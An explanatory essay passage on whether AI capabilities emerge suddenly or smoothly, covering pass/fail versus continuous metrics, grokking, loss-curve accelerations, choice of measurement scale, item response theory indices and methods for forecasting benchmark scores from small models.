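If runs either succeed or fail, the average score over many runs can rise gradually while the typical run's score jumps. In the following invented example, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 2%, and the probability of success grows with model size.

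| Model size | Probability of success | Average score | Score of a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The typical run jumps from failure to success between the third and fourth sizes, where the probability of success passes 50%. Developers of large models can rarely afford more than one run per size. In this example, a series with one run per size has a 40% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other series, results go up and down as size increases.

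The addition experiment followed this pattern. As models grew, the most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

In the counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the layers got wider. Accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, so the fall came from a lower chance of success. Wei had cited tasks on which performance falls before it rises as cases that a new metric would not smooth out. At least in this small example, separating successful runs from failed ones explains the fall.

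The share of successful runs depends on the cut-offs Zhao and colleagues chose, which were 20% accuracy for addition and 50% for counting. The choice matters little if almost every run is far from the cut-off. But if the weaker cluster slowly improves, runs can drift past 20% and make the chance of success seem to grow. The average score needs no cut-off, so it is safer evidence of a gradual change. Even the average can change suddenly, though. On the English questions, it rose from near zero to 80% when the share of practice sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%.

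### A problem for both sides

These results contradict the expectation that a continuous metric will turn a jump into a smooth curve, because the clusters persist in loss.

Some small models learned to add long numbers, and some much larger ones did not, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that an ability becomes available at a particular scale. The size at which a published curve jumps may therefore reflect the odds of success, or luck, more than the size of the smallest model that could learn the task.

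Zhao and colleagues find a minimum size, but it is smaller than the size at which the typical run succeeds. Successful runs on addition appeared suddenly at three layers, or at the second-narrowest width, and every run below those sizes failed. On the counting task, models with one layer failed on long sequences at every width, despite near-perfect accuracy on sequences as short as those in training. This looks like a real limit on what the network can compute, but it is hard to call it a discontinuity because layers can only be added one at a time.

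It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The addition and counting models were tiny and were tested on longer sequences than they were trained on. The copies of Qwen2.5 shared most of their initial weights, so they were not independent runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which language models trained with different seeds generally acquired abilities at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. That suggests luck matters less for many ordinary abilities than it did in the addition, counting and Qwen2.5 experiments.

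Two clusters also occur near a first-order phase transition, where a finite system can be in either of two phases. Researchers could test for such a transition with finite-size scaling, by checking whether the probability of success rises more steeply with training data in larger models. The comparisons so far include too few model sizes to establish a trend.

### Hidden states in a training run

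Labelling only the end of a run leaves out how it got there. Hu, Chen, Saphra and Cho (2023), a different group from the one that devised PassUntil, divided whole runs into phases with a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. Each measurement can depend on much earlier ones, as in the grouped records in earlier sections.

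*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers apply the method to training by recording several metrics during a run and fitting the model to the resulting series. A move from one hidden state to another marks a possible change in how the network is developing. Comparing runs this way can show whether they pass through the same phases.

The marks are only candidates, because the method also divides smooth processes into phases. Suppose a metric rises in a straight line from 0 to 100. A model with two hidden states would assign roughly the first half of the run to a state with an average of 25 and the second half to a state with an average of 75. It would report a transition near the middle, although the metric rose at a constant rate throughout. To be more convincing, a transition must be fast compared with the rest of the run and also appear in the original metrics.

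### Sudden changes within one run

Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids chance differences between models of different sizes. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps on pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

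They divided the pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "Paula references", had appeared word for word in the training text. The models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the rest. In most cases, random divisions of the same size did not produce such a long delay. The models apparently learned particular phrases before they could apply the grammar to new ones.

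Muckatira and colleagues also measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences, a continuous metric. For most kinds of grammar, this difference generally rose over the same period as accuracy, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The improvement on each kind of grammar was therefore concentrated in one part of training and was not a product of pass/fail scoring. But it took hundreds of the 2,000 steps, so it is better described as steep than as discontinuous. The selection of examples also favours visible transitions. Of 67 sets of sentence pairs, the researchers excluded 46 because the models learned them too early or never reached 80%. Further checks left six, and the researchers dropped one of those because it showed no delay.

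*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a stronger claim, based on a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. In all five runs, the output changed between about 230 and 250 epochs (passes through the training data), although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

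All of the researchers' main measures depend on labelling each word as correct or incorrect, which is exact match applied to single words. The researchers nevertheless present their measures as continuous and therefore safe from the objection about pass/fail scoring. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of words with one to five letters, and each letter is right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the average length of its correct words rises from 1.4 to 2.6 letters, only because longer words benefit more from better spelling.

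Another of their measures, the index of dispersion, is the variance of the number of correct words per 21-word window divided by the mean. The researchers interpret a value near 1 as randomness and a lower value as hidden order. The index started near 1 and fell for correct words, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. But if each word is correct independently with probability p, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones, so it would change in this way as spelling improved, without any new order. The measures are therefore less independent than they seem. Improved spelling alone does not explain why so much changed within 20 epochs, and a brief increase in errors at that point is harder to account for in this way. The researchers also leave finite-size scaling, the standard test for a phase transition, to future work.

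### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest sudden change within a training run. In a typical experiment, a small network learns addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It soon answers all the training examples correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. The loss on those examples also drops sharply, so the scoring rule did not cause the jump.

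The network changes more gradually on the inside. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out that a trained network used a method based on trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of this method was present in earlier checkpoints and found that it had grown steadily during the plateau, while the network still depended on memorized answers. Performance on new examples jumped once the general method was complete and the network had discarded the memorized answers.

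A continuous measure of behaviour can thus change abruptly even when a measure of the mechanism changes smoothly. But researchers found the measure of the mechanism only by analysing the internals of a network that had already finished learning, so no one watching the plateau for the first time would have known what to measure.

Grokking also comes closest to the strict sense of a phase transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* summarizes Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's theory of a simplified two-layer network. Their equations have two competing solutions, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. When the generalizing solution becomes more stable, the network switches to it abruptly, as in a first-order transition. This mathematical result about a simple model does not show that large language models behave the same way. Large language models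 usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas grokking experiments repeat a small set of examples many times.

Some changes in language models are sharp even under a continuous metric. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In their models, these formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. They also compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to measure how much a model benefits from a longer context. This metric changed abruptly in the same period, but the overall training loss had only a small bump. In later controlled experiments, many induction heads developed gradually, and the sharp change came from their combined effect.

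The average loss can hide sudden jumps in individual skills. If a model learned 1,000 skills at different times, and each suddenly lowered the loss by 0.001, the loss would appear to decline smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that every skill develops smoothly.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published data in which the average loss itself began to change at a different rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and disclosed OpenAI's own results. Perplexity is e raised to the per-token loss, so its logarithm is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the results cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an internal model. OpenAI tested all of them on the same set of its own code, which it had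 kept out of the training data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, leaving out the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Pass/fail scoring cannot explain this change, because the factor of seven was measured directly in the loss. Such scoring would have made the change look far more dramatic. If the loss is in natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 multiplies the probability of reproducing a given 100-token passage by about 9, and a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by about 6 million.

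An ordinary scaling law with steady growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration either. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so if computation grows at a constant rate, the yearly fall in loss should shrink. Something else must have changed, such as the pace at which computation grew, the training methods or the data, but the loss record alone doesn't show which.

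The result is a change of slope, like the bend that Du and colleagues found, not a sudden drop. Its date is uncertain because fitting two lines always produces a breakpoint, and a curve that steepened gradually over several months might fit the 13 points about as well. The horizontal axis is calendar time, which has no obvious equivalent of system size, so the record is not evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense.

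It also measures how well models predict code, which is different from what they can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Du and colleagues could predict test scores from loss because they compared models trained the same way and tested them before any later stage. When later training differs between models, ability can jump while pretraining loss stays the same.

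## Choosing a measurement scale and predicting the rise

METR used units of loss to measure the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's record. On another scale the factor would be different, and on some scale there would be no acceleration. Every claim that a capability rises smoothly or suddenly has the same problem, because it describes the shape of a curve, which depends on the axes.

### How relabelling an axis changes a curve

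Suppose a score y = f(x) rises continuously with scale x and never stays level. Each score then corresponds to exactly one scale, f⁻¹(y). Plotting f⁻¹(y) instead of y against x gives a straight line, because f⁻¹(f(x)) = x.

The new axis can be simple. The curve of Krajewski and colleagues, which fitted three of GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, becomes a straight line if the pass rate Q is plotted as −ln(−ln Q) against the logarithm of model size.

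| Parameters | Pass rate | −ln(−ln Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | −1.55 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | −0.91 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1.52 |

The pass rate rises by 26 points per tenfold increase in parameters in the first interval and by 64 in the second. The converted score rises by 2.23 and 2.15, so it is nearly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count.

Relabelling can also reverse a judgement about the pace of progress. Suppose the longest task an AI agent can do doubles every year.

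| Year | Longest task | Doublings so far | Pieces needed for a 16-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 | 1 |

Progress speeds up when measured in hours and is steady when measured in doublings. It slows down in the last column, which shows how many pieces someone would have to split a 16-hour project into for the agent.

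The horizontal axis matters just as much. If the pass rate is 1% at 1 billion parameters, 10% at 10 billion and 100% at 100 billion, it is proportional to size and forms a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the same three points look nearly flat at first and then rise sharply.

Some features of a curve stay the same under any smooth relabelling of the vertical axis. Better models stay above worse ones, and dips, flat stretches and true discontinuities all remain. If two series of models pass through the same score, relabelling multiplies both slopes at that score by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. An axis that straightens one curve will usually bend others, so a single straight line is weak evidence of regular progress, and many straight lines on the same axis are much better evidence.

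### What could make one scale the right one

Length has a natural scale because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Similarly, the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and with base-2 logarithms, each unit of loss is one halving of the probability. But these losses add up over pieces of text, not over skills. Raising the chance of a correct answer to an arithmetic problem from one in a million to one in 100,000 reduces the loss by as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, and most users would notice only the second change.

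A quantity can have an additive scale even if we can't measure it by laying units end to end, as we can with length. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved this for outcomes that depend on two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty. If the ordering of the outcomes meets certain conditions, we can assign numbers to both factors so that their sums reproduce the ordering. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. This is a strong argument for a privileged scale of ability, because the conditions are testable. One condition is that the same questions are harder for everyone, which real tests can easily violate.

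Another approach is to measure practical value, such as the hours of human work a model can replace. Nguyen and Fithian note that time horizons tie ability to a quantity people can interpret outside the test. A scale of practical value is the most relevant kind for someone deciding whether to use a model, but the value differs between users. Going from 99% to 99.9% correct cuts errors tenfold, which may be worth a lot to a bank and nothing to someone who checks every answer. If a company can stop checking answers only when fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, its savings jump at that point even though the pass rate changes smoothly.

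Researchers can also relate scores to pretraining loss, which follows simple laws over a wide range of scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data. The link between loss and capabilities is much weaker when models differ in their data and later training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from six families on hard reasoning tests. The rank correlation between loss on web text and test scores averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

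A scale is useful for forecasting if progress on it has been regular and stays regular in new models that were not used to choose it. It does not need to be the only right scale.

### Inferring ability from passes and fails

The S-shaped curve of item response theory can also be used in reverse, to estimate a latent score from a record of passes and fails. If questions differ in slope as well as difficulty, a model with ability θ passes a question with probability

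P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and a is the question's slope. A question with a high slope separates models with ability just below b from those with ability just above it.

Suppose a test has two questions with a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and a model passes the easy one and fails the hard one. The probability of this result depends on the model's ability:

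| Ability θ | Passes the easy question | Fails the hard question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 95% | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 26% |

The best estimate is the ability that makes the result most probable, which is 1. Abilities of 0 and 2 are almost as plausible, so a useful estimate needs many more questions. If the model had failed the easy question and passed the hard one, the best estimate would still be 1, because with equal slopes only the number of passes counts. But that result has a probability of only 7% at this ability, and a test that produced many like it would probably not fit the theory. If the model had passed both questions, the probability of that result would keep rising with θ, so there would be no finite estimate without harder questions.

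The method assumes that one number captures ability, that the chance of passing follows the S-shaped curve, and that answers to different questions are independent once ability is known. It also assumes that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, which is false if one developer trained its model on the test.

Even a perfect fit does not determine which scale is right. With a slope of 1, replacing θ by X = e^θ and b by D = e^b turns the formula into P = X/(X + D), which gives the same predictions. A model series that gains one unit of θ a year improves steadily on the first scale and exponentially on the second. Luce and Tukey's argument supports the first, because θ and −b combine by addition. But the argument requires questions to have the same order of difficulty for every model. This can fail if questions differ in slope, because their curves cross and the harder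 question for a weak model can be the easier one for a strong model.

### An index of many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark cannot cover many years of progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method, links easy and hard benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

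The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The published index fixes them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Comparing abilities on the original scale with METR's time horizons makes the numbers easier to interpret. Ability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85), and one unit on the original scale corresponded to about a 40-fold longer horizon. The frontier rose by 0.55 of these units a year, which implies that the horizon doubled about every four months.

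A single number leaves out some real differences between models. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

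Accelerations still appear on this scale. Epoch AI first estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results up to six months ahead. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen gradually fitted almost as well, so the data do not establish whether there was a sudden break.

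The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them much for. But only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

A nonlinear rescaling of the index could turn the record of the best models into a straight line. It could not change the ratio of the slopes for reasoning and non-reasoning models at the same score, so comparing them there avoids this problem. In a later update, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but the two series overlap only around a score of 137. Near that score, non-reasoning models gained about 11 points a year (from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025) and reasoning models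 about 23 (from 136.6 in September 2024 to 142.7 in December). This roughly twofold difference is based on few models, and many of their scores are uncertain by several points.

The pace may have increased again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the earlier trend for reasoning models, a rise of 14 points a year from the first one, gives about 167.

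*FrontierCS 2* (2026) applies the method to individual computer science tasks. It combines pass/fail results with the margin by which each attempt beat or missed a human's solution, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. The resulting index ranks AI agents almost exactly as their pass rates do, so the choice of scale here mainly affects the size of the gaps between agents.

### Why a smooth curve can be hard to forecast

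The second half of the usual definition of emergence is unpredictability, and even a smooth curve can be hard to predict. When small models rarely pass, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the pass rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of scale. An evaluator gives 1,000 questions to two models, the second ten times the size of the first, and fits the curve to their results.

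| Passes, smaller model | Passes, larger model | Further growth needed for a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 700-fold |
| 4 | 7 | 640 million-fold |

None of these results would be surprising if the true pass rates were 0.2% and 1%. In a real example from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but it solved 12%.

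Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five model families on 12 benchmarks. The loss on the correct answer was closely related to training computation, but the relationship weakened at each step from loss to accuracy. Accuracy depends on how the probability of the correct option compares with those of a few specific wrong options, which can fluctuate as models grow.

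For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and pass. A larger model might give the correct option 0.40 but a wrong one 0.45, and fail. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not have predicted the failure, so the evaluator would also have to forecast the wrong options' probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for these might be possible.

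### Finding a signal in small models

One solution is to measure very low pass rates directly. Hu and colleagues used PassUntil, their method of repeating a question until the model passes, to forecast the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. Their forecast was within 0.05% of the result. That accuracy is impressive, but the model was fairly small and the forecast covered one kind of task. The method is also expensive when the pass rate is low. *Hinted Scaling Laws* cites a cybersecurity test that costs about $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt. At a pass rate of 1%, a single pass would cost an average of $300,000 to $500,000.

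In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) gave small models extra training on examples of a task and found that accuracy began to rise at smaller model sizes. With more examples, the rise began at even smaller sizes. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated back to models with no extra training. They tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and in some cases could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. That is a short range, since successive generations of models may differ by much more.

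*Hinted Scaling Laws* extrapolates over a longer range by using three kinds of hint to make the questions easier. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and masking shows it the solution with some words hidden. Logit mixing multiplies a stronger model's raw scores for the possible tokens by a hint level H and adds them to the weaker model's scores, so that the stronger model helps choose each token.

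For each method, they fitted one curve to all the results, with C for the logarithm of model size or training computation:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is a floor at which accuracy can stay until the rise begins. Two models have the same predicted accuracy whenever β₁C + β₂H is the same, so a hint acts like extra scale. If C counts factors of ten in computation, adding one unit of H has the same effect as adding β₂/β₁ such factors. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original benchmark.

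The longest extrapolation used Delphi, a series of language models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ floating-point operations. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved 2% or less of the problems in GSM8K. With logit mixing, a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's computation, predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores gave a prediction 13 points too low.

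Across Delphi and four families of finished chat and reasoning models, forecasts that averaged truncation and masking had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for forecasts from ordinary curves. The averaged forecasts were closer than the ordinary ones to the largest model's score in 17 of 19 comparisons. On the Qwen2.5 family, the averaged forecast was off by 3 points, compared with 88 for the ordinary one.

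These results are strong evidence that a flat curve can hide predictable progress, but weaker evidence that the method would work as an early warning. The larger models already existed. The main results also exclude families in which no model ever passed, so they don't show how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. Truncation and masking require a correct solution, and logit mixing requires a stronger model that uses the same tokens. Differences between training runs also affect the predictions. With logit mixing on Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged up to three runs at each size, but 10.2 points when they used only one.

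The same study found that a continuous metric is not always a better guide than pass/fail scores. It ranked seven weak models by their loss on reference solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and the ranking was no better than chance. Two pass/fail measures, the average pass rate and the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts, also gave almost unrelated rankings of the models.

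### Forecasts from an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues developed an alternative for models that cannot yet solve a problem. They gave the model an expert's solution, written in their experiments by another language model, and recorded the model's predictions for each token. Their measures included whether the expert's token was among the model's top few predictions and how uncertain the prediction was. They combined 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

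| Use | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | 18 models, with two of six reasoning tests held out each time | Rank correlation 0.81 | 0.36 for loss on web text |
| Choosing training data | 25 data sets, using small models to predict which would be best for a 1-billion-parameter model | Over 85% of pairs in the right order | Similar accuracy from benchmark scores took about 10,000 times the computation |
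| Forecasting later in training | One 7-billion-parameter model, from its first 80,000 steps to step 1.4 million | Average error 2.4 points | 5.9 points for loss, 5.5 for computation |

The last experiment comes closest to predicting a rise, but its results were more mixed than the average suggests. The proxy was the most accurate of the three predictors on only five of the ten benchmarks. On a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, it missed the final score by 6.9 points, while a curve based on computation was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy as comparable to the other predictors even where it was less accurate, which is too generous for OpenBookQA. The experiment also followed a single model through training, so it does not show that the method can use small models to predict the scores of large ones. The ten benchmarks were multiple-choice tests that don't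 require long reasoning.

The first two experiments support a more limited use of proxies, which is to help developers choose between models or data sets even if the proxy doesn't predict exact scores. No proxy was best in every setting, so developers still need results from related tests to choose one.

### When small experiments mislead

All these methods assume that small models are good evidence about large ones. Lourie and colleagues studied when this assumption fails for pretraining loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million.

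The main problem was poorly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. When researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no reliable law. With 64 combinations they found an imprecise law, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models needed this many trials because fewer combinations worked well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model.

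On these figures, four random attempts have a 28% chance of finding at least one good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A developer who makes the same few attempts at every model size will therefore tend to underrate the small models. This could make the improvement with scale look steeper than it is, even without pass/fail scoring.

Long extrapolations can be unreliable even with good settings. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further away, mostly because the fits gave different estimates of the lowest achievable loss. Small models' losses are far above that limit, so they contain little information about it.

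This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion about which network design is better. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm networks, which have normalization layers before each main block, with post-norm networks, which have them after it. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Pre-norm was better at all the sizes they tested, and it stayed ahead in the extrapolated curves when they assumed that both designs had the same lowest achievable loss. When they let each design have its own limit, the curves eventually favoured post-norm.

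Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They recommend comparing designs by loss while keeping the training data fixed, because the model with lower loss should then be more capable overall. A developer can use this method to improve a model without knowing which abilities it will gain, but it is not enough for someone who needs warning of a particular dangerous ability.

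### Disagreement about predictability

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The review dates from February 2026, before *Hinted Scaling Laws* and the experiments by Lourie and colleagues.

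Models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Fitting a better curve to the earlier scores would not have predicted this, because the improvement came from a new way of using the models. Forecasts based on scale assume that prompts, tools and later training stay the same or keep improving at their past rate.

Even the steady trends in that review have proved hard to extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues extrapolated the trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5, the horizon would reach about ten hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the one reported for GPT-6 Astra. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the size of the error is uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
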